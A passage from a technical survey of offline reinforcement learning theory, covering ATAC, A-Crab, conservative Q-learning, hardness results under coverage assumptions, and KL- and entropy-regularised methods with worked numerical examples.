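| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 39.7 | 94.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 46.5 | 111.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 82.6 | 104.9 | 114.2 |

PSPI scores below the data policy on three of the six logs, while ATAC does so on none. Cheng and colleagues used simulator scores to choose β separately for each log and method, as Liu and colleagues did with their CartPole thresholds. ATAC did worse on human demonstrations with a robot hand, scoring 53.1 on a pen-turning task against 207.8 for the data policy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy class could not represent the behaviour of the people who produced the data.

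### A-Crab: weighting errors instead of squaring them

ATAC's loss falls as n^(−1/3), and Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that on some problems it falls no faster at the recommended β. They attribute this to the squared Bellman error. Their algorithm, A-Crab, keeps the rest of ATAC and replaces Ê with

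max over w in W of | average over the log of w(s, a) · (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π)) |.

W is a class of weight functions that must contain the comparator's density ratio, dπ/μ. Because the Bellman error is not squared, the randomness of the next state averages out, so there is no double-sampling problem and no need for completeness.

In the example with states s, x and y, the false function is 0.5 too low at x and 0.5 too high at y. The policy visits x and y equally often, so the errors cancel when weighted by the policy's density ratio, and the false function passes the test. This does no harm, because the function still gives the correct value of 0.45 from s.

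A-Crab's bound depends on the root-mean-square of the density ratio over the data, and the largest ratio appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. Suppose an action makes up 0.01% of the data and the comparator policy takes it 1% of the time. The largest ratio is 100, but the root-mean-square is only 1.4.

| Method | Extra condition | Loss falls as | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
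| Scoring every policy | Completeness | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| PSPI | Completeness | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| ATAC | Completeness | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| A-Crab | W contains the comparator's density ratio | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

ATAC has a better rate than PSPI in this table because its analysis assumes a policy class of fixed size. With PSPI's growing policy class, the two have the same rate.

The tested version of A-Crab is further from the theory. Its W contains every function between 0 and a constant, and it keeps ATAC's squared error as a second regulariser. Zhu and colleagues tried eight values of the constant and report higher returns and less variation between seeds than ATAC on several D4RL logs. ATAC had no comparable extra setting to tune, so some of the gain may come from tuning the constant.

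### Why stage-by-stage regression does not fit

Fitted Q-iteration works backwards from the last decision, and each regression treats the previously fitted function as fixed. The later values are therefore already fixed when the learner reaches the first decision. Computing the version-space score instead means choosing the values at all stages together, because which later values to lower depends on how much each one affects the value at the first decision.

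Suppose a ten-step chain has one action, no discounting, a tenth of the data at each step and a tolerance of 0.001. The lowest consistent function spreads the error evenly, lowering each step by 0.032 and the starting value by 0.32. A backward pass with pointwise pessimism, as in PEVI, lowers each step without information about how much of the tolerance the other steps will use. To be safe, it has to lower each step by 0.1, the most that the whole tolerance allows, which lowers the starting value by 1.

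A faithful implementation therefore has to solve the minimax problem over all stages at once. Jiang and Xie write that such problems are hard to tune with neural networks and lack the practical tricks developed for backward regression. ATAC's code relies partly on those tricks, including the delayed copies, which they think breaks the guarantee.

### Separate policy classes

PSPI's softmax step sets the action probabilities in each state independently. In robotics, the policy is usually a separate neural network, so changing its parameters for one state also changes its behaviour in others. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, call this contextual coupling.

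Suppose a policy must use the same action probabilities in two states. Action A gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action B does the reverse. Episodes last one step and start in state 1 with probability 0.9, but only 40% of the log comes from state 1. An actor that maximises the critic's values over the log picks B, which averages 0.6 on the log but 0.1 when deployed. Always taking A would average 0.9 when deployed. This happens even though the critic is exact and, if the log contains both actions equally often, the coverage coefficient for always taking A is only 4.5. Coverage does not help because A's advantage over B is positive in state 1 and negative in state 2, so its average can be negative over the log but large over the comparator's states. Squared errors cannot cancel in this way because they are never negative.

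Li and colleagues prove that any update using only statistics of the logged distribution fails on at least one of two such problems, even with infinite data. Reweighting the logged data to match the current policy avoids this result, but estimating the weights often requires all-policy coverage again.

One remedy regresses the critic's advantages on the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities and moves the parameters in the direction of the fitted coefficients. Because the loss is squared, coverage extends the error bound from the data to the comparator, leaving a bias of √(C · ε_CFA), where ε_CFA is the error of the best fit. In the two-state example, starting from equal probabilities, the best fit has an error of 0.24 and the bias is 1.04, more than any policy can lose. The guarantee is useful only if the policy class allows a close fit to the critic's advantages. Another update minimises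 the worst average error over all density ratios up to C. It tolerates mismatch better, but the user has to know C fairly accurately.

They also replace ln|A| in PSPI's bound with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the comparator and the starting policy. This divergence stays finite for Gaussian policies over continuous actions, so PSPI's guarantee extends to them. Their results for separate policy classes require smooth log-probabilities. Extending these results to deterministic policies, or to the diffusion policies common in recent offline learners, is still an open problem.

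## Penalising high values in the regression loss: conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps the round-by-round regression of fitted Q-iteration, which version-space scoring cannot do, and adds one term to the loss. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their implementation added about 20 lines of code to a standard deep learner, which is probably part of the reason CQL spread.

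### The added term and its solution in a table

Each round evaluates a policy π with ordinary targets, y = r + γ · fₖ₋₁(s′, π), where f(s, π) again averages f over π's actions. The new function minimises

α · { average over logged states of f(s, π) − average over logged pairs of f(s, a) } + ½ · mean squared difference between f(s, a) and y

The first average lowers the values of actions to which π gives high probability, and the second raises the values of logged actions. The coefficient α sets the strength of both.

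In a table every entry can move freely, so the minimum needs only one derivative per state-action pair. Let β(a|s) be the share of action a among the log's entries for state s, and let ȳ(s, a) be the average target for the pair. The state's own share of the log multiplies every term and drops out. What remains for the pair is

α · (π(a|s) − β(a|s)) · f(s, a) + ½ · β(a|s) · (f(s, a) − ȳ(s, a))².

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by β(a|s) gives

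f(s, a) = ȳ(s, a) − α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

The solution is the ordinary backup minus a penalty. The penalty is positive for actions that π takes more often than they appear in the log. It is negative for actions that π takes less often, which raises their values by at most α. Averaged over π's own actions, the penalty equals α · (Σₐ π²/β − 1), which is never negative and is zero only when π = β.

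The penalty does not depend on how often the state appears in the log, because the state's share of the data cancels out. CQL therefore treats an action according to its probability within a state, as BCQ does.

### The 101-arm example

With α = 0.001, the policy that always takes a rare action that paid 1 has a ratio π/β of 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the action's value falls to 1 − 0.001 × 999 = 0.001. For the policy that always takes the good action, the ratio is 1.11 and the value barely changes, at 0.6999. A learner that compares only these single-action policies picks the good action at any α above about 0.0003. Subtracting 1 from every reward does not change this choice, because the penalty does not depend on the rewards.

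Random policies are harder to deal with. At α = 0.001, a policy that spreads its choices evenly over the 50 or so lucky actions takes each with probability 0.02, so the ratio is only 20 and the penalty is 0.019. Its score of 0.981 is the highest of any policy, but it earns 0.5. At α = 0.1, the highest-scoring policy puts about 12% of its probability on the lucky actions and earns 0.675. The best α is near 0.34, where the highest-scoring policy earns 0.685. A larger α moves its earnings back towards the data policy's 0.68.

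The version that Kumar and colleagues run for discrete actions uses the softmax of the current values instead of a separate policy, which turns the first average into log Σₐ exp f(s, a). The values and the softmax then converge together. With α = 0.05, the lucky actions end at about 0.40 and the good action at 0.75, so the greedy choice is correct. The softmax is nearly flat when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it gives each lucky action a probability of about 0.013, which is 13 times its share of the logged data. Any α above roughly 0.022 is enough to make the greedy choice correct here.

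The penalty also does not depend on the size of the log. If the log grew a thousandfold with the same proportion of each action, each rare action would have 1,000 trials and a reliable average, but the penalty at a fixed α would not change. The user therefore has to lower α as data accumulate.

### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues proved two lower bounds for policy evaluation. If the loss contains only the first average, the penalty is α · π/β, and for a large enough α the fitted value lies below the true Qπ(s, a) for every action in every logged state. Adding the second average makes the estimate less pessimistic but weakens the guarantee. The average of f over π's actions then lies below the policy's true value in each logged state, but f may be too high for individual actions.

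Both results assume a tabular Q-function and that every action occurs at least once in every logged state. Kumar and colleagues extend the second bound to linear functions and to a linearised model of neural networks. The α required for the second bound is inversely proportional to Σₐ π(π/β − 1) and to the square root of the number of visits to the least-visited state. The sum is zero in any state where π matches the logged action frequencies β, and no finite α is then enough.

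In the rare-state gamble from the section on action limits, the winning action is the only one recorded in the rare state, so its share is 1 and CQL does not penalise a policy that takes it. The gamble therefore keeps its inflated value of 2. If the log contains both first actions equally often, CQL scores the gamble above the sure reward of 1 at every α.

No single α makes the score a lower bound for all policies at once. A small tilt towards lucky actions raises the estimate in proportion to the tilt, while the penalty grows only with the square of the tilt. Even at α = 1, the highest-scoring policy in the 101-arm example scores 0.687 but earns 0.682. The overestimate is tiny, but it means the score is not a lower bound for the policy the learner chooses.

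The lower bound for the full algorithm, in which the policy changes from round to round, does not account for sampling error and holds only if the policy changes slowly. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the policy network with a learning rate three to ten times smaller than the value network's.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in the tabular case, the policy with the highest CQL value maximises its return in a model built from the logged data, minus α/(1 − γ) times the average penalty over the states it visits. Penalising values therefore has the same effect in this case as penalising the policy. The paper uses this result to derive a safety guarantee that, like SPIBB's, compares the learned policy only with the data policy.

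### Coverage and realisability are not enough

The Q-learning form of CQL and pessimistic Q-iteration both try to learn an optimal Q-function. Chen and Jiang (2019) conjectured that the weakest natural assumptions, all-policy coverage and a function class that contains Q⋆, cannot guarantee this from a reasonable amount of data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

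In their construction only the first action matters. The safe action leads to a state with a known reward. The risky action leads to a random member of a hidden subset of "middle" states, and no policy can reach the others. A reachable middle state leads to X, which pays 1 for ever, or to Y, which pays nothing. An unreachable one leads to Z or to Y, and the reward in Z makes all middle states equally valuable. The problem belongs to one of two families:

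| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged middle transitions that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of logged middle transitions that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of the risky action at γ = 0.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 |
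| Value of the safe action at γ = 0.9 | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The log samples all middle states evenly, so the frequencies of X, Y and Z are identical in the two families. The reward in Z would distinguish them, but no policy can reach Z, so a log with full coverage may omit that reward. The learner can then tell the families apart only if the log contains the same middle state more than once. Two visits to one state both end in X with probability 1/32 in the first family and 1/16 in the second. When there are many middle states, such repeats are rare.

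Foster and colleagues prove that every method needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. This holds even though the coverage coefficient is at most 16 and the function class has only two functions, including the Q-function of every policy. They attribute the difficulty to over-coverage, in which data from irrelevant states make the relevant data hard to identify. The problem remains when real policies collect the data, but the number of samples needed then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

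Realisability alone is enough under either of two stronger conditions. One is that transitions are deterministic, which removes the double-sampling problem. The other, from Xie and Jiang (2021), is that no transition leads to a next state with much higher probability than that state has in the logged data.

Bellman completeness also rules out the construction. In family 2, the backup of family 1's Q-function is three times as large at reachable middle states as at unreachable ones. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for every hidden subset, and its log-size would grow with the number of states. The construction therefore left open whether completeness also suffices when the data cover only the optimal policy.

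### Adding completeness under single-policy coverage

It does not, as the 2026 result of Liu, Snyder and Wei in the first section showed. The details explain why a tiny difference in reward can cost so much. The first action, u or v, pays 1 with probability 1/2 or 1/2 + Δ. The better-paying action leads to a random state in group B, and the other to a random state in group A. Every state in A leads to one final state and every state in B to another, where the last action pays as follows:

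| Final state | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| After group A | 1 or −2 | −2 or 1 | 0 |
| After group B | 0 or −2 | −2 or 0 | 1 |

The log contains only z in the final states. The optimal policy goes to group B, takes z and earns 1.5 + Δ. Going to A is worth 1.5 to a learner that knows whether x or y gives a reward of 1, so all four functions in the class give every middle state the value 1. A learner without that knowledge would average −0.5 by guessing, so it should take z in A too and earn 0.5 in total. Confusing two actions whose optimal values differ by Δ usually lowers the return by Δ, but here it lowers it by 1 + Δ.

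The log consists of separate transitions. Some record which middle state followed u or v, and others record where a middle state leads, so the learner can connect two of them only if they share a middle state. With a million states in each group, 100 entries for each of the three steps, and Δ = 0.001, the proof gives an average loss of at least 0.45, compared with 0.5 for blind guessing.

Complete episodes would immediately reveal the connection, so Liu, Snyder and Wei add layers in which the logged policy often takes an action that leads to a random state in either group. In nearly every logged episode, the states after that action then give no information about the first action. Many episodes are still needed unless there are few states, the horizon is short or Δ is large.

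A clear reward difference does not always help either. If the rewards of u and v differ by 0.1, the learner can soon identify which has the higher reward, but not which leads to group B. It therefore cannot match a comparator policy that goes to B and takes z, even though the data cover that policy well.

Results from several groups now fit together like this:

| Data cover | Class contains | Further condition | Learnable in general? |
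|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy | Every Qπ | None | No |
| Every policy | Q⋆ | Completeness | Yes |
| One policy | Every Qπ | Completeness for each policy's backup | Yes |
| One policy | Q⋆ | Completeness | No |
| One policy | Q⋆ | Completeness and a linear class | Yes |
| One policy | Q⋆ | Completeness and a value gap | Yes |
| One policy | Regularised Q⋆ | Completeness and a regularised objective | Yes |

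### Separating estimation from decision

In the hard family, completeness lets the learner narrow the class to a few candidates for Q⋆, but the learner still cannot choose an action. Liu, Snyder and Wei therefore split the loss into the error in estimating Q⋆ and the difficulty of making a safe decision given the remaining candidates.

The usual rule takes the candidate with the lowest starting value and follows its greedy policy. Suppose there is one state and two candidates remain. The first gives actions x and y values of 1 and 0, and the second gives them values of 0.49 and 0.51. The second has the lower maximum, so the rule picks y, which loses 1 if the first candidate is true. Picking x would lose at most 0.02, whichever candidate is true.

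Their method instead chooses a random mixture of policies that minimises the worst loss over all environments whose Q⋆ is still a candidate. An environment gets less weight if the remaining candidates have large Bellman errors along that environment's optimal path. The data cover the true environment's optimal path, so these errors are small there and the true environment keeps nearly its full weight.

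The decision is manageable under any of three conditions. One is a gap Δ between the best action and the rest in every state. Chen and Jiang used such a gap in 2022, but their method needed to know its size or to interact with the environment, and the new method needs neither. Another condition is for continuous actions, where the best action has no gap to its neighbours. It requires the value to fall fast enough as actions move away from the best one.

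The remaining condition is a regularised objective that penalises the policy at every step for its distance from a reference policy, for example by τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy is then unique and changes smoothly with the values, so the loss grows with the square of the policy error. A loss of ε is therefore reached with a number of samples n proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work by Uehara and colleagues. This improvement applies to the regularised objective, and the loss in plain reward still shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

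The constant also grows quickly as the penalty weakens. With H = 10 steps, the factor that multiplies the estimation error is about 123,000 at τ = 1 and 12 million at τ = 0.1.

Regularisation does not make the hard family learnable. If the reference policy takes only z in the final states, the regularised value is 0 throughout group A and 1 throughout group B, so a small class can no longer contain the right function for every arrangement of the groups. If the reference policy takes all three actions, the regularised optimum does too, and the log does not cover it.

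The estimation error is small if the class is complete, or if a second class contains the optimal policy's density ratio, as in A-Crab. A third condition is that the average Bellman errors of all policies depend on only a few numbers. This condition also requires pairs of transitions that come from the same randomly chosen policy, and without them the required sample size can be exponential in the horizon. Any of the three decision conditions works with any of the three estimation conditions, and seven of the nine combinations are new.

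### A guarantee for CQL beyond tables

Liu, Snyder and Wei also give the first sample-size bound for CQL with a general function class. They analyse a single minimisation in place of the round-by-round loop:

average over the log of [f(s) − f(s, a)] + λ · (estimated mean squared Bellman error)

Here f(s) is the best regularised value in state s. Their λ multiplies the Bellman error, so a large λ corresponds to a small α.

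The first term is pessimistic because, if f satisfies its own Bellman equation on the log, minimising the term means minimising the starting value. For such an f, f(s, a) is the reward plus f at the next state. The differences f(s) − f(s, a) along an episode therefore telescope to f(s₁) minus the rewards collected, which are fixed by the log. CQL thus applies the lowest-starting-value rule from the two-candidate example without building the set of candidates.

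Let C⋆ be the coverage coefficient of the regularised optimum and L the logarithm of the class sizes divided by δ. The loss, in the regularised objective, is at most a constant times

(H⁴/τ²) · ( λH²L/n + HC⋆/λ ).

The best λ grows as √n, so the weight on pessimism should fall as 1/√n, as in the tabular theorem. The loss then also falls as 1/√n. With H = 10, τ = 1, C⋆ = 2 and L = 20, the bound would need about 16 trillion transitions to guarantee a loss of at most 1, even if its constant were 1. The bound assumes completeness and that the logged states at each step follow the distribution produced by the previous step's transitions. It does not cover the separate networks and sampled actions used in the deep version.

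### Why the filter's guarantee does not conflict

Pessimistic Q-iteration also learns a single Q-function and has a guarantee under partial coverage. This is consistent with the hard family because the guarantee assumes completeness for the filtered backup, and the hard family is complete only for the ordinary backup.

Before applying the filter, we add 2 to each final reward so that none is negative. The filter rejects x and y, which never occur in the log. The filtered backup then gives 2 to the middle states in group A and 3 to those in group B, while every function in the class gives 3 to both. Middle states make up a third of the log, and the fit is off by 1 on half of them, so the mean squared error stays at about 0.17 however much data there is. The filter's bound multiplies the square root of this error by C.

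Enlarging the class restores completeness, but with 1,000 states in each group, the class then needs a function for every way of dividing the 2,000 states in half. This raises the logarithm of its size from 1.4 to about 1,380. Every episode starts in the same state, so U = 1, and the threshold b must lie below the density of a single middle state, which makes C at least 6,000. Both the logarithm and C grow with the number of states, as the lower bound requires.

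### CQL in practice

In 2020 CQL's advantage was largest on logs that mixed good and bad policies. These are D4RL scores from Kumar and colleagues, averaged over four seeds, next to the best of their five baselines:

| Log | Best baseline | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Walker, medium | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Half-cheetah, random and expert | 53.0 | 92.5 |
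| Hopper, random and expert | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker, random and expert | 2.7 | 91.1 |

On the largest mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, CQL scored about 15 and every baseline scored 0. With 1% of the logged frames from the Atari game Q*bert, CQL scored 14,012 and the best alternative scored 384. All five published baseline scores for the walker's "mixed" log are identical to those for its "medium-expert" log, so one row is probably a copying error.

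By 2026 CQL was used mainly as a baseline and as a component of other methods. Liu, Snyder and Wei call it one of the most widely adopted baselines in offline reinforcement learning. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), which studies teams of agents that learn several tasks from logged data, adds the CQL term to its loss and lets the user draw the penalised actions from a uniform distribution.

Other work tries to correct the excess pessimism of conservative Q-learning. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the one-step backup with one that uses longer stretches of each logged trajectory. This keeps the learned values closer to those of the data policy, so the learner needs a smaller penalty to stay near the data. They report that their method consistently scores higher on D4RL than single-step methods.

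On the medium logs, the 2020 version of CQL now scores well below the best 2026 methods in the earlier, rough comparison across years.

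## Regularising the policy: entropy, closeness to the data, and smoothness

In the tabular setting, conservative Q-learning has the same effect as penalising the policy for its distance from the data. A learner can also apply such a penalty directly, subtracting it from the reward at each choice of action. The backup then computes the best value under this combined objective, and the regressions stay the same as in fitted Q-iteration.

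### The soft backup

Let p_ref be a reference policy and τ the weight of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, so that each step costs τ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. Given the estimates f(s, a), the best compromise between value and penalty has a closed form:

soft value(s) = τ · ln Σₐ p_ref(a|s) · exp( f(s, a)/τ )

π(a|s) = p_ref(a|s) · exp( f(s, a)/τ ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions

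Soft Q-iteration uses the target y = r + γ · soft value(s′) in every round and outputs π at the end instead of the greedy policy. When τ is small, π is nearly greedy among the actions that the reference policy takes, and as τ grows, π approaches the reference policy.

An entropy bonus is almost the same thing with a reference that picks every action equally often. The learner receives τ times the policy's entropy, −Σₐ π ln π, which measures how random its choices are. The soft value becomes τ · ln Σₐ exp(f(s, a)/τ), which is τ ln|A| higher than the KL version. Here are the backups for a state with two actions whose estimates are 5 and 3, with τ = 1:

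| Backup | Value | Probability of the action with estimate 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus | 5.13 | 0.88 |
| KL, reference picks each half the time | 4.43 | 0.88 |
| KL, reference picks it 10% of the time | 3.49 | 0.45 |

The KL-regularised value lies between the average action value under the reference policy and the maximum action value. The entropy-regularised value is at least the maximum, so an entropy bonus does not protect an offline learner from overestimates. The regulariser brings the logged data into the backup only if the reference policy is the data policy, a choice known as behaviour regularisation.

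Both penalties add a bias that more data cannot remove. Let π_τ maximise reward plus the entropy bonus, which is between 0 and τ ln|A| per step. Because the bonus is never negative, the total for π_τ is at least the optimal policy's return without the bonus. The bonus makes up at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ) of that total, so π_τ loses at most this much return. With τ = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.01 × 1.386/0.1, or about 0.14.

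With the KL penalty, the loss is at most τ/(1 − γ) times the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the data policy, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits. At the same τ and γ, this bound is about 0.01 if the data policy takes the optimal action 90% of the time, and 0.69 if it takes that action 0.1% of the time.

### KL on the 101-arm example

In the 101-arm log, the good action has a share of 0.9 and an average reward of 0.7. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 100 rare actions paid 1 in their only trial. With the data policy as the reference, the closed form gives the good action a weight of 0.9 · exp(0.7/τ), the lucky actions together 0.05 · exp(1/τ), and the unlucky ones 0.05:

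| τ | Good action | Lucky actions together | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 10⁻¹² | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.07 | 0.681 |
| 10 | 0.902 | 0.05 | 0.680 |

At τ = 0.01 the penalty for moving all the probability to the lucky actions is only τ ln 20 = 0.03, while the apparent gain in the log is 0.3. The learner therefore loses 0.2, as unconstrained fitted Q-iteration does, and would pass back a value of 0.97 to an earlier state. At τ = 1 the good action gets probability 0.907, barely above its 0.90 under the data policy. The best weight, about 1.18, also gives 0.907. In this example, KL regularisation either moves the policy to the lucky actions or keeps it close to the data policy.

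As in conservative Q-learning, the user must lower the weight as data accumulate. Even with exact estimates, a learner with τ = 1 would take the good action only 92% of the time and earn 0.683.

An entropy bonus does worse because it gives no advantage to an action with 900 trials. As a result, the good action never receives more than 1.1% of the probability, whatever weight the bonus has.

### Why the log-ratio is a weak restraint

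Jiang and Xie explain that the penalty is weak because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the data policy's action probabilities, so a moderate penalty allows an exponentially large ratio. They add that recent work on language models trained from human feedback found such penalties insufficient on their own to keep a policy within the data.

The χ² divergence, Σₐ π²/β − 1 with β the data policy, grows with the ratio itself. It is also the quantity that conservative Q-learning charges on average in a table. For a policy that always takes one action, the two penalties compare as follows:

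| Share of the action in the log | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a lower bound against KL regularisation in offline reinforcement learning and uses χ² instead. It credits Zhan and colleagues (2022) with a guarantee for a χ²-regularised method under single-policy coverage. But χ² does not solve the 101-arm example. A policy that spreads over all 50 lucky actions has a χ² divergence of only 19, and conservative Q-learning, which uses this divergence as its penalty, earned at most 0.685 there.

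Jiang and Xie also point out that a limit on action ratios controls only their product along a trajectory. Importance sampling measures coverage by this product, which can be far from the ratio that matters for a value function. In the ten-step combination lock, suppose a policy always continues and the data policy continues half the time. The KL divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, so the total penalty is 6.9τ. The policy reaches the last state in every episode and the data policy in one of 1,024, so the coverage coefficient at that step is 1,024. In the earlier process with a single state that always returns to itself, always choosing the same action also gives a penalty of 6.9τ when γ = 0.9, but the coverage coefficient is only 2. The two policies receive the same penalty, although the data cover the second about 500 times better.

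The rare-state gamble defeats the KL penalty as it defeated conservative Q-learning, because the penalty on the only recorded action is zero.

A penalty on the policy does not change the regression used to fit the Q-function. In deep learners, extrapolation error in the value network can therefore still outweigh the penalty, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (2021).

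### Minimax soft-Q-learning

A method with no built-in protection against overestimation typically needs all-policy coverage, according to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026). In *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage*, Uehara, Kallus and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee that requires the data to cover only one near-optimal policy, without explicit pessimism or Bellman completeness. Their method assumes that the data policy is known and penalises the learned policy's KL divergence from it.

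They look for the smallest function, in mean square over the data, that satisfies the soft Bellman equation at every logged pair. A multiplier l(s, a) acts as the price of violating the equation at a pair. The learner therefore searches two classes, F for the value function q and G for the multiplier l:

min over q in F, max over l in G, of the average over the log of { ½ q(s, a)² + l(s, a) · [ r + γ · soft value of q at s′ − q(s, a) ] }

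As in A-Crab, the Bellman error appears without a square, which avoids the double-sampling problem. The term ½q² makes the minimum unique and lets the proof bound the squared error of q itself, whereas most earlier methods bound only its Bellman error. If G is linear or a kernel class, the inner maximum has a closed form.

The guarantee needs two realisability conditions, that F contains the soft Q-function q⋆ and that G contains the matching multiplier l⋆. To define l⋆, each logged pair (s, a) starts with weight μ(s, a) · q⋆(s, a), and these weights are propagated forward under the regularised optimal policy with discount γ. The multiplier l⋆(s, a) is the total weight at (s, a), summed over all steps, divided by μ(s, a).

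The two-state process from the first section shows how this replaces completeness. The function class there contained only (0, 0) and the true function, (0.9, 1), and fitted Q-iteration never left (0, 0). With 60% of the data from s₁, the multiplier l⋆ is 0.9 at s₁ and (0.4 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9)/0.4 = 2.215 at s₂. The loss is then 0.4 × 2.215 = 0.886 for (0, 0) and 0.443 for the true function, so the learner picks the true function.

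The multiplier condition can be as demanding as completeness. In the hard family that Foster and colleagues built, every middle state has the same value, but only the reachable ones receive weight from the start. The multiplier is therefore larger at those states, and G would need a separate function for every possible hidden subset.

Uehara and colleagues bound l⋆ by the largest reward divided by (1 − γ), times a coverage coefficient, but this bound is missing a factor of 1/(1 − γ). For example, a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.9 has q⋆ = 10 and l⋆ = 100, but its coverage coefficient is 1, so their bound is 10. The theorem is unaffected because it leaves the bound on G as a free quantity.

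The data must cover the regularised optimal policy when it starts from the logged states, which keeps l⋆ finite. The data must also reveal errors in q at the states this policy visits from the real starting distribution. A coefficient defined relative to the function class measures this second form of coverage, so the starting states may lie outside the logged data, as when doctors apply a trial's results to a different population.

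That second coefficient averages equally over all the recorded actions in a state, which is part of how the method works without explicit pessimism. In the tabular 101-arm example, the coefficient is (1/101)/0.001 ≈ 9.9, compared with 1.1 for the good action alone. "Coverage of a single policy" here means coverage of that policy's states and every action recorded in them. The learner gives unrecorded actions zero probability, but a lucky result from an action tried only once can still mislead it.

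For a fixed τ, the learned policy's loss relative to the regularised optimum falls as n^(−1/4). To compete with the true optimal policy, the user lowers τ in proportion to n^(−1/8), and the loss relative to that policy then also falls as n^(−1/8). At this rate, reducing τ tenfold requires 100 million times as much data.

A second version drops the penalty, uses the ordinary maximum in the loss, and picks the best recorded action. This greedy choice can change abruptly when the values change slightly, so this version needs a margin condition. In the states the optimal policy visits, the probability that the best action's value exceeds another's by more than 0 but less than t must be at most (t/t₀)^m. If two treatments are equally good at some blood pressure and their values separate at a steady rate on either side, m is 1. If the best action always beats the rest by at least a fixed amount,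 m is infinite.

To derive a rate from the margin exponent m, let δ be the root-mean-square error of the fitted values, which falls as n^(−1/4). For any t > 0, the greedy choice can be wrong only in states where the gap is below t or the error exceeds t/2. These events have probabilities of order t^m and δ²/t², which balance when t^(m+2) = δ². A wrong choice may lose the full range of values even when the gap is tiny, because the learned policy may choose wrongly again later.

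| Method | Transitions for a loss of ε | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with shrinking τ | ε⁻⁸ | 256 times |
| Zhan and colleagues | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times |
| Greedy version, m = 1 | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times |
| Greedy version, m = 2 | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times |
| Greedy version, fixed gap | ε⁻² | 4 times |

### Fast rates for the regularised objective

If the user wants to optimise the regularised objective itself, learning can be much faster. Suppose two actions have the same true value, the reference picks each half the time, and τ = 0.1. A learner that overestimates one of them by 0.1 takes it 73% of the time and loses 0.011 in the regularised objective. If the error halves to 0.05, the loss falls to 0.003, about a quarter as much. The loss grows with the square of the estimation error, and the squared error falls as 1/n, so the loss does too.

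Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, proved this rate for Q-learning on finite problems with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. They credit Chen and colleagues (2026) with the same dependence on ε for a form of fitted Q-iteration in two-player games. Their first algorithm, KLQ, is ordinary Q-learning with the soft value in its targets and no pessimistic penalty. Up to constants and logarithms, it needs

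e^(H(H+1)/τ) · H⁸SAC / (τε)

transitions for a loss of ε, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. C is the coverage coefficient of the regularised optimal policy at the worst-covered step.

The soft policy takes every action that the reference takes, so the log must contain all of those actions in the states that the policy visits. This holds when the reference is the data policy, although C can still be large. The policy's randomness also introduces the factor A, which is absent from bounds for deterministic policies.

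With H = 10 and τ = 1, the exponential factor is about 6 × 10⁴⁷. In a one-step problem it is e^(2/τ), which is 7.4 at τ = 1 and e²⁰⁰ at τ = 0.01. The 101-arm example also fails when τ is small. Hao and colleagues remove the factor by adding pessimism. Their second algorithm, KLPQ, subtracts a penalty from each target, as pessimistic Q-learning does, and never lowers an estimate from one update to the next. It needs about H⁷SAC/(τε) transitions.

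In the 101-arm example, the count-based penalty from the section on pessimistic value iteration lowers the good action's estimate to 0.63 and a lucky action's to 0. With these estimates, the soft policy takes the good action 94% of the time at τ = 1 and almost always at τ = 0.01. A light KL penalty is safe when the estimates are pessimistic, and the learner no longer has to imitate the data to avoid the lucky actions.

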